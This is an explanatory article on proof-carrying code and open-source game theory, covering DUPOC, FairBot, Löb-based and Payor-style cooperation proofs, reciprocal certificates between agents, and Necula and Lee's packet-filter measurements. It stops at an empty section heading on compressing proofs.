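# Proof-Carrying Commitments: How Complex Agents Can Certify That They Will Cooperate

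## Background: code that carries its own proof, and games between programs that read each other

A proof-carrying commitment is a statement about how an agent will act toward others, together with a proof of it that a computer can check. An agent here is any program that chooses actions for a person, a company or another program, such as one that books hotels or negotiates supply contracts. The idea draws on work from the 1990s, when computer scientists found a way for a program's supplier to attach a proof that the program obeys a rule, so that the recipient can run it without trusting the supplier. It also draws on work by game theorists and logicians, who began asking in the 1980s what happens when the players of a game are programs that read each other before they move.

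Cooperation often benefits an agent only if the other side cooperates too, so it helps each agent to know in advance what the other will do. A program's code determines its behaviour, but the code is often unavailable to the other side. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a client who hires another company's shopping agent. The agent may favour its provider's products, and the client may be unable to inspect how it chooses. Access to the code does not always solve the problem. In a 2013 tournament, programs received each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate, but according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing the code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it.

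Language models have since become fairly good at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the source of 239 human-written strategies for a repeated game and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model they tried, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they masked the class names and 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that use randomness were harder to classify. Newer models would presumably score higher, but their predictions would still be estimates, and an opponent who knows what mistakes a model makes can write code to exploit them. The strategies were also written in ordinary Python, whereas an agent whose policy is stored in the weights of a neural network has no comparable source code to read.

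Requiring agents to be simple would make their behavior easy to predict, but it would exclude useful agents that have to price a contract or plan a trip. A certificate is a machine-checkable proof that an agent, or one of its actions, has a stated property. With certificates, an agent can be as complex as its makers like, as long as the proof about it is easy to check. The producer is the party that supplies the agent and its certificate, the consumer is the party that relies on the certificate, and the checker is the program that decides whether a certificate proves a given statement.

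### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, introduced the technique for operating systems. An application can sometimes run faster by putting a small piece of its own code inside the kernel, the privileged core of the system, instead of passing data back and forth. For example, a packet filter checks each message arriving from the network and selects the ones the application needs. Such code is untrusted, and a stray memory access could crash the machine.

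The kernel could interpret the filter step by step and check every memory access as it happens, but this is slow. It could demand a cryptographic signature, but a signature only establishes who wrote or compiled the code. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) points out that even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. Proof-carrying code replaces both methods with the following procedure.

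1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations that foreign code may perform and the conditions under which it may perform them, and it fixes what holds when the code starts and what must hold when it returns.
2. A verification-condition generator, a program that both sides have, turns the code and the policy into one logical formula. If the formula is provable, the code obeys the policy.
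3. The producer proves the formula and ships the proof along with the code.
4. The consumer runs the generator again on the code it received, and checks that the enclosed proof is a proof of the resulting formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the consumer runs the code as often as it likes, with no further checks while it runs.

A toy filter shows what the generator does. Suppose the policy lets a filter read only the sixteen memory cells from address p to p + 15, which hold the packet, and specifies that register r0 holds p at the start. The filter loads the contents of cell r0 + 8, adds 1, and returns the result. The generator works backward from the end. The return and the addition add no conditions, because the policy doesn't restrict the result and the addition doesn't access memory. The load adds the condition that cell r0 + 8 be readable. Together with the starting assumption, this gives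 the formula: for every value of r0, if r0 = p, then p ≤ r0 + 8 ≤ p + 15. The formula is true because 0 ≤ 8 ≤ 15.

Real code has branches and loops. At a branch, the generator requires each path to be safe under the condition that leads to it. For a loop, the producer has to supply an invariant, a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point in the loop. The formula then states that the invariant holds on entry and that each pass preserves it. The producer does the hard part, which is finding the invariants. The consumer takes no risk by accepting them, since a false invariant only makes the formula unprovable.

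The consumer also needs no protection against tampering. If someone intercepts the toy filter and changes the 8 to 40, the consumer's generator yields p ≤ r0 + 40 ≤ p + 15, which is false, so no proof of it exists. If the attacker changes the 8 to 12, the code is still safe, but the checker rejects the enclosed proof because it belongs to a different formula. The attacker could also write a matching proof, but then the consumer would be running safe code. If the attacker makes the filter add 2 instead of 1, the formula stays the same and the old proof passes. The filter still reads only the packet but returns a different number, which the policy doesn't cover. Every alteration therefore leads either to rejection or to code that obeys the policy, because the consumer derives the formula from the code it received rather than taking it from the producer. As the last case shows, a certificate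 guarantees only the property in the policy, and the producer can do anything the policy doesn't restrict.

What remains for the consumer to trust is the trusted base: everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to mean what it appears to mean. In Necula's system this comprises the checker, the policy with its generator and proof rules, and a mathematical model of the processor. He kept the checker small by encoding formulas as types and proofs as objects of those types, so that checking a proof amounts to type-checking, and a naive implementation fits on a couple of pages. His central theorem concerns soundness, the property that a checker accepts no proof of a false statement. If the formula has a proof and the starting conditions hold, the program reads only memory that the policy allows, and if it ever finishes, it finishes in a state that satisfies the policy's closing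 condition. (The theorem does not guarantee that the program finishes.)

This scheme does not limit how complex the code can be. The filters in Necula's experiments were written in hand-tuned assembly language and ran ten times faster than equivalent interpreted ones, while checking a proof took milliseconds. The scheme relies on the belief that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Recent work applies the same division of labour to AI agents. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), the consumer sets a policy and the agent submits a certificate with each proposed action. Ciliberto and colleagues require a new proof before each tool call.

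The kernel's policy for the packet filter concerns memory, and the proof holds whatever the kernel does afterwards. An agent deciding whether to cooperate, however, is playing a game with another agent. It wants a proof of how that agent will treat it, and that agent may be waiting for the same assurance in return.

### The prisoner's dilemma and program games

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the temptation to cheat. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, and they play only once. The payoffs here are the traditional ones, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also use. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

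| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 5 for defecting on a cooperator (the temptation), 3 for mutual cooperation (the reward), 1 for mutual defection (the punishment), and 0 for cooperating alone (the "sucker's payoff"). If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3, and if the other player defects, it earns 1 instead of 0, so defecting is better either way. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

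*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions directly. Each program can read the others before choosing its player's action. Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions to carry out and a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others stay the same.

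His solution to the dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 had described the same program. When both players submit it, they cooperate and each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium of a game played only once. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

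The exact-copy program compares the two texts character by character, so it takes little computation and needs no understanding of its opponent, but it is brittle. Adding a space to one copy or renaming a variable makes both programs defect, even though the change affects nothing else about their behavior. Two companies that build their agents separately will never submit the same file. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot and likens a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Checking against a list of approved texts reduces the problem, but somebody still has to decide in advance which agents belong on the list.

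Another approach is to simulate the opponent by running its code and copying whatever it does. But when two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld fixed this by having the program, with some small probability, cooperate without running a simulation, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. The programs most relevant to certificates reason about the opponent's code instead of running it.

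### DUPOC

DUPOC stands for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, define it with a limit k on the length of the proofs it considers:

```
DUPOC(k), given the opponent's source code:
    search all proofs of at most k characters for a proof that
        "the opponent, given DUPOC(k)'s source code, cooperates"
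    if the search finds one: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

The search tries every string up to the length limit and passes each to a checker. Barasz and colleagues had earlier published a version without the limit, called FairBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) explains that no algorithm can decide in general whether a proof of unbounded length exists, so DUPOC needs the limit to be a program in the usual sense. No proof of anything interesting fits into ten characters, so DUPOC(10) defects even against a program that ignores its input and always cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, a proof that this program cooperates fits easily.

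No opponent can exploit DUPOC, in the sense of getting it to cooperate and then defecting on it. DUPOC cooperates only after its search has found a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. If the logic is sound, anything with a proof is true, so the opponent does cooperate. DUPOC therefore never cooperates alone, and its payoff is 3, 5 or 1, never 0. This holds regardless of the opponent's size or purpose and of how the search found the proof, but it assumes that the checker works and that the code DUPOC reads is the code that will run. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have verified the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof.

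DUPOC also cooperates with far more programs than the exact-copy program does. For large k, it cooperates with copies of itself, by a bounded version of a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, and with programs written quite differently. Oesterheld took DUPOC and three other programs designed in earlier work for robust cooperation, including his own simulation-based program, and showed that any two of them cooperate with suitable settings, whereas the exact-copy program cooperates with none of the four.

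DUPOC's safety has a drawback. It defects against some opponents who would have cooperated, because its search fails to find a proof that they will. Critch and colleagues call cooperation legible when another agent can verify it within its limited resources, and they note that opponents made of "spaghetti code" go unrewarded however willing they are to cooperate. When DUPOC defects against such an opponent, the opponent gets 0 and DUPOC gets 5, even though DUPOC is not designed to exploit cooperators.

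Sometimes no short enough proof of cooperation exists. The clearest example is CUPOD, "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", which is DUPOC with the two actions exchanged. It cooperates with everyone except opponents that it can prove will defect. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but they could not prove it. The two programs would have to act in opposite ways if the proof checker inside them treated the two actions symmetrically, but it need not. Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture for a proof system that does. In that system, one axiom states that the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" stand for 0 and 1 without fixing which is which, so exchanging the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. One of the two programs must therefore cooperate while the other defects. Since no program can exploit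 DUPOC, the one that cooperates is CUPOD, for every value of k. DUPOC defects because no proof that CUPOD cooperates fits within its limit.

In other cases a proof exists but would take too long to find. The definition above has DUPOC try strings in alphabetical order, and each additional character multiplies the number of candidates by the size of the alphabet. With fifty symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of a hundred characters. In theory DUPOC(k) finds every proof within its limit, but a real machine running this search would not reach a one-page proof. Better search methods help, and people who verify software use them daily, but no method finds short proofs quickly in every case.

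### Handing over the proof

The order in which DUPOC searches for a proof doesn't affect its final action. Critch and colleagues observe that if the generator of candidate strings happened to output the right proof first, two DUPOCs would finish in a tiny fraction of a second and cooperate. They suggest writing the program so that it tries the right proof first. Alternatively, the opponent can send a candidate proof to try first along with its code.

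The exchange then works like proof-carrying code, with the opponent as the producer and DUPOC as the consumer. DUPOC itself uses the code it received to write the certified statement, the exact sentence that the certificate has to prove: this program cooperates when given DUPOC(k)'s source code. It then runs the checker on the string that came with the code. If the checker accepts, DUPOC cooperates at once. If not, it falls back on its own search and behaves just as it would have without the string. A DUPOC that skipped the fallback would use less computation and be no easier to exploit, but it would defect against every opponent that sends nothing, including those simple enough for its own search to verify.

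DUPOC is safe as long as its checker accepts no proof of a false statement, whoever supplies the proof. An opponent therefore gains nothing by sending a forged proof, and can at worst waste the time that one check takes. Honest agents whose code is hard to analyse gain a good deal from supplying their own proofs, because whoever built the agent may know why it cooperates, and may even have built it with the proof in mind. CUPOD's outcome doesn't change, because it has no proof to send within DUPOC's limit.

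When DUPOC faces a cooperator that it cannot verify, DUPOC gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. With a certificate, both get 3, so the cooperator has reason to provide one. DUPOC's owner has little reason to count on the 5, though, because a player who expects cooperation to go unrewarded will submit a program that defects, and both will get 1.

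## How two agents can certify cooperation to each other

A certificate is easiest to produce for an agent whose cooperation doesn't depend on anyone else's. A program that always cooperates can send DUPOC a short proof that it does, and needs no proof in return. But such a program gets 0 against anyone who defects, so most players will want an agent that cooperates only if the other side does. When two such agents meet, each is both a producer and a consumer of certificates, and each one's action depends on the other's.

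Suppose Alice submits program A with certificate a, and Bob submits program B with certificate b. Each program reads the other's code and certificate and then acts. The certificates cannot both prove cooperation on the exact inputs the programs will receive. To do so, a would have to prove "A, given B and b, cooperates", and b would have to prove "B, given A and a, cooperates". A proof contains the sentence it proves, so a would contain all of b plus other symbols, making a longer than b. By the same reasoning, b would be longer than a, which is a contradiction.

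Alice and Bob could replace the quotation with a cryptographic digest, a short fingerprint calculated from a text. But Alice would still need the digest of b to finish a, and Bob would need the digest of a to finish b.

One way around this is to let the agents search for proofs, so that their actions depend only on each other's code. Another is to certify how an agent treats a whole class of agents rather than a single opponent.

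### The bounded Löb theorem

A supplied proof saves DUPOC time but doesn't change its action, which depends only on the opponent's code. A certificate about DUPOC therefore doesn't have to quote any other certificate. The actions of two DUPOCs still depend on each other, though, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. It seems that a proof of cooperation would have to show that one program finds a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on without end. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do. After discussing it in small groups for around five minutes, around 95% guessed that the search would end without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

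In fact they cooperate if k is large enough. This follows from the parametric bounded Löb theorem (Critch, 2016). In Löb's original theorem, which allows proofs of any length, a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of C, then C is true" can also prove C. Critch's version limits the length of the proofs, as any real agent must. It uses the following notation.

- S is the proof system that the agents use. It can be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, or an extension of it.
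- □[n] φ means that S has a proof of φ with at most n characters. This is itself a statement of arithmetic, because a number can encode a proof.
- p[k] is a statement about a number k, such as "DUPOC(k), given DUPOC(k)'s source code, cooperates".
- f is an increasing, computable function that eventually exceeds some fixed positive multiple of lg k, the logarithm of k. A proof about a particular k has to write k down, which takes about lg k digits, and f has to leave room for them.
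- k1 and k2 are fixed numbers. The statements hold for every k above them.

```
If, for some k1,    S proves:  for all k > k1,  □[f(k)] p[k] → p[k]
then, for some k2,  S proves:  for all k > k2,  p[k]
```

The condition in the first line requires S to prove that if p[k] has a short proof, then p[k] is true. DUPOC meets this condition with f(k) = k and k1 = 0. If a proof of at most k characters shows that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy, the search will find it, and DUPOC(k) will cooperate. This is clear from the code, even without knowing whether such a proof exists. The theorem then implies that S proves cooperation for every k above some threshold.

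Critch and colleagues explain the reasoning in four steps. Below, C means "the two DUPOCs cooperate", and □ means "there is a proof short enough for the agents to find". The steps leave out the exact proof lengths.

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that means "if there is a proof of this sentence, the agents cooperate". In symbols, Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → C.
2. Show that a proof of Ψ would yield a proof of C. Anyone who has a proof of Ψ can check it and so also prove that Ψ has a proof. Ψ itself says that C follows from this. So □Ψ → □C.
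3. By DUPOC's code, a proof of C makes the agents cooperate, so □C → C. Combined with step 2, this gives □Ψ → C. But that is exactly what Ψ says, so Ψ is true.
4. The first three steps are a proof of Ψ. So □Ψ holds, and by Ψ the agents cooperate.

The argument doesn't have to work through the regress, because a single self-reference in Ψ is enough. Critch's contribution is to track the proof lengths. The proof of C in step 2 is longer than the proof of Ψ it builds on, but he shows that it still fits within the limit when k is large.

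The theorem can establish mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation, depending on which action a proof triggers. The same argument, with the actions swapped, shows that two CUPODs, which cooperate unless they find a proof of defection, defect against each other for large k. CUPOD looks more generous than DUPOC but does worse against a copy of itself.

The two programs also don't have to be copies of each other. Barasz and colleagues treat the unbounded case as follows. Let A stand for "program 1 cooperates with program 2" and B for "program 2 cooperates with program 1". The programs' code implies □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so it would make both true, and "A and B" then follows by Löb's theorem. The programs can be written in different languages and can even use different proof systems, as long as both systems include a common one that is strong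 enough for the argument. Critch proves a bounded version for programs that are "G-fair", which roughly means that they cooperate with every opponent whose cooperation is easy to verify.

Agents can also certify that they will cooperate with a certain probability. Critch and colleagues describe a DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. When two of these agents meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 95%.

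These proofs don't depend on the order in which the agents try candidate strings, so two DUPOCs can still try a supplied proof first. The exact proof varies with how each agent implements DUPOC, so someone has to adapt it to the two programs.

### Agents that check without searching

The argument for cooperation depends on the proof search, even though a supplied proof makes running it unnecessary. Without the search, the program would cooperate if the string it receives proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defect otherwise. It would be short and fast, and no opponent could exploit it if the logic is sound. But it would no longer meet the condition of the bounded Löb theorem, which requires that the existence of a short proof of cooperation lead to cooperation. DUPOC meets this condition because its search finds the proof, whereas a program that only checks proofs would cooperate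 only if it received one. The step from □C to C therefore fails for the checking program, and the rest of the argument fails with it.

The action of such a program also depends on the string it receives, so a statement about its action has to include that string. This brings back the quotation problem, and two of these programs always defect against each other, whatever their owners send. Suppose A cooperates. Then b is a valid proof that B cooperates, and if the logic is sound, B does cooperate. But B cooperates only if a is a valid proof that A cooperates. Each certificate would then have to contain the other, which is impossible.

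The proof of cooperation therefore relies on what DUPOC would do if no one supplied a proof, so DUPOC's search matters even when it never runs. A DUPOC that gives up after a minute and defects doesn't meet the condition, because there may be a proof within its length limit that it would take longer to find. The full search would take far longer than any real agent could wait, so a certificate that doesn't rely on it would be better.

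### Certifying a general property

The certificates a and b had to quote each other because each described one action against one opponent. Alice could instead prove something about A alone, namely that it cooperates with every program that comes with a proof of the same property. The construction below is an illustration, not a published result, though it has close published relatives. The property is:

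> F(x): for every program r and every string s, if s is a valid proof of F(r), then x, given r and s, cooperates.

The diagonal lemma, a standard result in logic, allows F to appear in its own definition. The construction starts with a formula G(y, x) meaning "for every program r and string s, if s is a valid proof of the sentence that results from putting r into formula number y, then x, given r and s, cooperates." G does not refer to itself. Putting a program into a formula and checking a proof are mechanical operations on text, which arithmetic can describe. The lemma guarantees that for any such G there is a formula F for which S proves, for every x, that F(x) holds exactly when G(the number of F, x) does.

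F refers to itself in the same way that a program prints its own source code. It contains a template and an instruction to put the template into itself, and the resulting text is F. This way, F doesn't need to contain a full copy of itself, which would make it longer than itself. Barasz and colleagues use the lemma to let FairBot, the version of DUPOC without a length limit, refer to itself, and Critch states it for formulas with a free variable, such as the x in F(x). This doesn't create a liar paradox, because F(x) depends only on whether a given string is a proof of F(r), which a checker can determine, and not on whether F(r) is true.

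The simplest program with this property is the following, here called Reciprocator.

```
Reciprocator, given the opponent's code r and a string s:
    write out the sentence F(r)
    if the checker accepts s as a proof of F(r): cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

F(Reciprocator) is true because, whenever s is a valid proof of F(r), Reciprocator writes out F(r), the checker accepts s, and Reciprocator cooperates, which is all F requires. Proving this formally means verifying that the code writes the right sentence and that the checker accepts every valid proof, which is ordinary program verification. The proof doesn't use Löb's theorem or any assumption about what the opponent will do.

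Now suppose Alice writes such a program in Python and Bob writes one in Rust. The exchange goes like this:

1. Before they meet, Alice proves F(A) and Bob proves F(B). Neither needs to know that the other exists.
2. They exchange code and certificates.
3. A writes out F(B) and checks Bob's certificate against it. The check succeeds, so A cooperates.
4. B does the same with F(A) and Alice's certificate, and cooperates.

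Neither certificate mentions the other, so the length problem disappears. Alice can also reuse her certificate with every opponent, whereas a proof about how A treats B works only with B.

Bob's program can be much more complicated than Reciprocator. It might run the check first and, if the check fails, use a large language model to decide what to do. Bob can still prove F(B) without analysing the model, since a valid certificate makes the program cooperate before the model runs. But F doesn't cover the other cases, and an opponent without a certificate might defect after persuading the model to cooperate.

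Reciprocator has no such weakness. It cooperates with an opponent r only after checking a proof of F(r). If the logic is sound, F(r) is true, so r cooperates with any program that comes with a valid proof of F. Reciprocator comes with one, so r cooperates. (By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S can't prove its own soundness, so the players have to take this on trust, as DUPOC's owner does.)

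This argument assumes that r receives Reciprocator's certificate. Suppose the connection fails after Bob's certificate has reached Alice but before hers reaches him. A cooperates, while B receives no valid proof, defects, and gets 5. F(B) is still true, because it covers only the case in which B receives a valid proof. Bob could fake such a failure. The players therefore need a way to guarantee the exchange, such as a server that collects both programs and both certificates before running either program.

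With that guarantee, two Reciprocators with their certificates are an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, and both players get 3. Suppose Bob switches to any other program r with any string s. If s is not a valid proof of F(r), Alice's Reciprocator defects, and Bob gets at most 1. If s is a valid proof, Alice's Reciprocator cooperates, but F(r) is then true, so r also cooperates and Bob still gets 3. To get 5, he would have to defect while Reciprocator cooperates, which would require a proof of a false statement. As with DUPOC and the exact-copy program, there is also a worse equilibrium in which both players always defect.

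Alice and Bob have to agree on much less than the owners of two exact-copy programs do, but they still need to agree on the sentence F, including the proof system and the way it describes programs. FairBots are more flexible because they can cooperate while using different proof systems. If two groups of agents settled on different versions of F, a program could still cooperate with both by accepting a proof of either version and carrying a certificate for each.

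### Withholding cooperation from unconditional cooperators

A program that always cooperates has property F, because it cooperates in every case that F covers. Reciprocator defects against it if it comes without a proof of this, but cooperates if it comes with one, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, which Barasz and colleagues consider a serious defect. They designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

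PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system to check whether another agent defects against DefectBot. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires knowing that the proof system is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs this check in Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Critch and colleagues list as an open problem whether a version of PrudentBot with limited computation exists.

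With certificates, there is a simpler solution. Replace the "if" in F with "if and only if":

> F*(x): for every program r and every string s, x cooperates on input (r, s) if and only if s is a valid proof of F*(r).

A strict version of Reciprocator, which defects unless it is given a proof of F*, has this property, as we can again verify by reading its code. For the same reasons as before, two strict programs cooperate, no opponent can exploit them, and they form an equilibrium. An unconditional cooperator doesn't have the property, because it also cooperates when the string is empty or nonsense. If the logic is sound, there is no valid proof that it does, so the strict program defects against it and gets 5. The strict program doesn't need the stronger axiom, because its action depends on whether one particular string is a proof, and a finite check can determine that.

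Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots are desirable in a population because they might drive out unconditional cooperators, which would make it harder for programs that always defect to survive.

But F* also excludes many agents that are not unconditional cooperators. Bob's program with the language model does not satisfy F* if the model ever cooperates with an opponent that has no certificate. Reciprocator and its strict version defect against each other, since a proof of F is not a proof of F*, whereas PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other. A milder rule would keep F and add only that x must defect against DefectBot, as PrudentBot's test does. But a program could pass this test by recognising DefectBot's code and defecting only against it.

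### Constructions that avoid Löb's theorem

Other researchers have looked for simpler proofs of cooperation between agents that search. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, uses a lemma that he credits to James Payor. Here □x means that x has a proof of any length. If S proves □(□x → x) → x, then S proves x. Read x as "everyone cooperates". The agents cooperate if they can prove that a proof of cooperation would be enough to bring it about. The proof of the lemma takes six lines:

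```
1.  x → (□x → x)          true of any x
2.  □x → □(□x → x)        from 1
3.  □(□x → x) → x         the assumption
4.  □x → x                from 2 and 3
5.  □(□x → x)             because S has just proved line 4
6.  x                     from 5 and 3
```

By Critch's count, a proof using Löb's theorem takes about eighteen lines. Payor's lemma also doesn't need a special sentence like Ψ, because the agents' own condition for cooperating already has the right form. Critch states the result for a group of three, in which each member checks that everyone would cooperate if an argument for cooperation convinced all of them. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the proof uses only two rules of inference: if S has proved a statement, it can prove that the statement is provable, and if S can prove both an implication and its premise, it can prove the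 conclusion. The proof therefore works in logics where Löb's theorem doesn't.

Payor's follow-up, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, includes a version for two agents that is shorter still. Bob cooperates if he finds a proof that Alice does. Alice cooperates if she finds a proof of "if there is a proof that I cooperate, then Bob cooperates". That sentence describes Bob's code, so Alice finds a proof of it and cooperates. Bob can follow the same reasoning to prove that Alice cooperates, so he cooperates too. This avoids circularity because Alice only checks what Bob would do if he could prove her cooperation, and doesn't need to predict whether he will.

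*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) states the same condition in terms of betrayal. A player betrays an opponent by defecting even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair player defects if and only if it can't rule out that its opponent betrays it. Fair players never betray anyone, because a proof that the opponent cooperates rules out betrayal by the opponent, so the fair player cooperates. Two players who know that both are fair therefore know that neither will betray the other, and both cooperate.

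Never betraying anyone is the published property closest to F. A player has this property toward all opponents and can establish it before knowing whom it will meet. But betrayal depends on whether a proof exists, so a fair player has to find that proof itself, whereas F concerns a proof the player already has.

*Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) notes that Payor's condition is equivalent to FairBot's, so the new definition of fairness doesn't produce a new kind of agent. According to *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, proving that equivalence takes Löb's theorem after all, and Payor added a note that his mechanism "really does echo Löb's theorem". The new definition does make the argument easier for people and provers to follow. This gain is for agents with no time limit, since □ in these proofs allows proofs of any length. Critch sketched a bounded version in a comment on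 his post but said he had not yet written out the calculations precisely.

### The attempt to recognise "nice" opponents

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* (2026), a post, describes an attempt to have the consumer test for a general property itself, with no certificate. In Oesterheld's simulation program, each call leads on average to slightly less than one further call, so the chain dies out. With two or more opponents to simulate, each call leads to more than one further call, and the number of calls grows without limit. To avoid this, the proposed strategy would check whether an opponent is "nice", meaning that it won't try to exploit a program that it believes will cooperate. The strategy would cooperate with nice opponents and defect against all others.

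The first test was to run the opponent against a program that always cooperates and see whether it cooperates back. An exploiter can pass by detecting the test. It runs the program it is facing without giving it an opponent. A program that always cooperates still does so, and the exploiter cooperates with it. A program that tries to run its opponent crashes, and the exploiter defects against it. The author concludes that an opponent can detect any test that uses such a naive program, because it can read the code of whatever program it is playing.

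The second test edited the opponent's code, replacing every simulation of what the tester will do with "cooperate". If the edited program can no longer defect, the tester counts the opponent as nice. This cuts the loop much as Payor's construction does, and a commenter on the post calls the betrayal definition "the provability version" of niceness. An early version of the edit replaced too much, which a program could exploit by simulating how its opponent treats DefectBot. The author fixed this by replacing only the calls in which the opponent simulates the tester playing against the opponent itself. The rules would also have to forbid programs from disguising such calls, for example by copying their opponent under another name.

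The author calls the attempt a failure because two problems would remain even if all of this worked:

- **The tester doesn't recognise its own copy.** It inspects its opponent's code without ever simulating the opponent, so the edit finds nothing to replace. The analysis can't tell what the copy will do, and both defect. Counting inspections as simulations would help, but then an exploiter could rewrite its opponent's code to "always defect", inspect the result, and have the edit turn that into "cooperate" as well.
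- **A nice opponent may fail to recognise the tester.** The post gives the example of BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second, copies the result, and defects if time runs out. The edit removes the slow simulation, so the tester judges BudgetBot to be nice and cooperates. In the real game the simulation may take too long, and then BudgetBot defects.

Certificates for F avoid the first problem because the diagonal lemma builds the self-reference into the sentence. Reciprocator doesn't have to determine what its copy will conclude about it, since the copy's certificate already establishes how the copy treats any program with a valid proof.

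BudgetBot would fail to get a certificate, because F concerns what a program actually does when it runs under its time limit. But F covers strings of every length, and any real agent would run out of time on some of them, so no real agent has property F. Setting a limit L, so that F covers only programs and strings of at most L characters, fixes this. An agent then needs enough time to check any certificate of up to L characters, and its own certificate must also fit within L. A large enough L leaves room for that certificate, because writing L takes only about lg L digits and the rest of the proof can be the same for every L.

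## How large certificates are and what checking them costs

The length limit L must be large enough to allow useful certificates and small enough that an agent can check them in the time it has. Whether one value can meet both conditions depends on how fast certificates and their checking times grow as the agents they describe grow.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee measured this for four packet filters, which they wrote in assembly language for the DEC Alpha, a 1990s processor. Filter 1 accepted every Internet Protocol packet. Filter 2 accepted only those from a given network, Filter 3 accepted traffic between two given networks, and Filter 4 accepted packets addressed to a given port. The safety policy let a filter read the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, write only to the scratch memory, and jump only forward in its code. An accepted certificate therefore proved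 that the filter touched no other memory and always finished.

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | 8 | 15 | 47 | 28 |
| **Code and certificate (bytes)** | 385 | 516 | 1,024 | 814 |
| **One-time check (milliseconds)** | 0.78 | 1.07 | 2.35 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Checking them took roughly 0.46 milliseconds plus 0.04 milliseconds per instruction.

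Necula and Lee compared the certified filters with three other ways of running untrusted filters, using a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network. The kernel's standard interpreter took between 0.78 and 1.92 microseconds per packet, about ten times as long as the certified filters. Filters written in Modula-3, a language whose compiler adds safety checks, were also slower. Filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts a check at each memory operation, were slower too. The comparison with fault isolation is the most informative because it used the same hand-written assembly code with the checks added. The certified filters ran about 25% faster, which is a rough measure of how much the run-time checks slow a filter down.

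Filter 4 made up the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3, and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets per second, so even 28,000 packets took only about half a minute. An agent that checks a counterpart before a single deal can't spread the checking time over thousands of uses, so its check has to be fast.

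### Why certificates grow with the code

These filters are tiny. If the trend held, a program with a million instructions would take 40 seconds to check on the same machine. Some growth is unavoidable in this design because the verification-condition generator has to read every instruction, since any it skipped could overwrite the kernel's memory. The proof also needs a part for each instruction that could break the policy.

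*Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* (Wu, Appel and Stump, 2003) reports that proof size is roughly proportional to program size times the average number of variables in use at the start of each block of code. For typical programs, this is only a little worse than linear in program size.

In the worst case, the formula grows exponentially with the number of branches in the code. When the code branches, the formula includes the conditions for both paths, and if the paths meet again, everything after that point appears in it twice. Ten such branches in a row produce 1,024 copies of whatever follows. Necula and Lee had not run into this in practice, but they suggest that the producer can supply an invariant at the point where the paths meet, as it does for a loop, so that the code after that point needs only one proof.

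Even linear growth is a problem for agents that run on large neural networks, because a proof with one step per operation would have billions of steps.

### Compressing the proof

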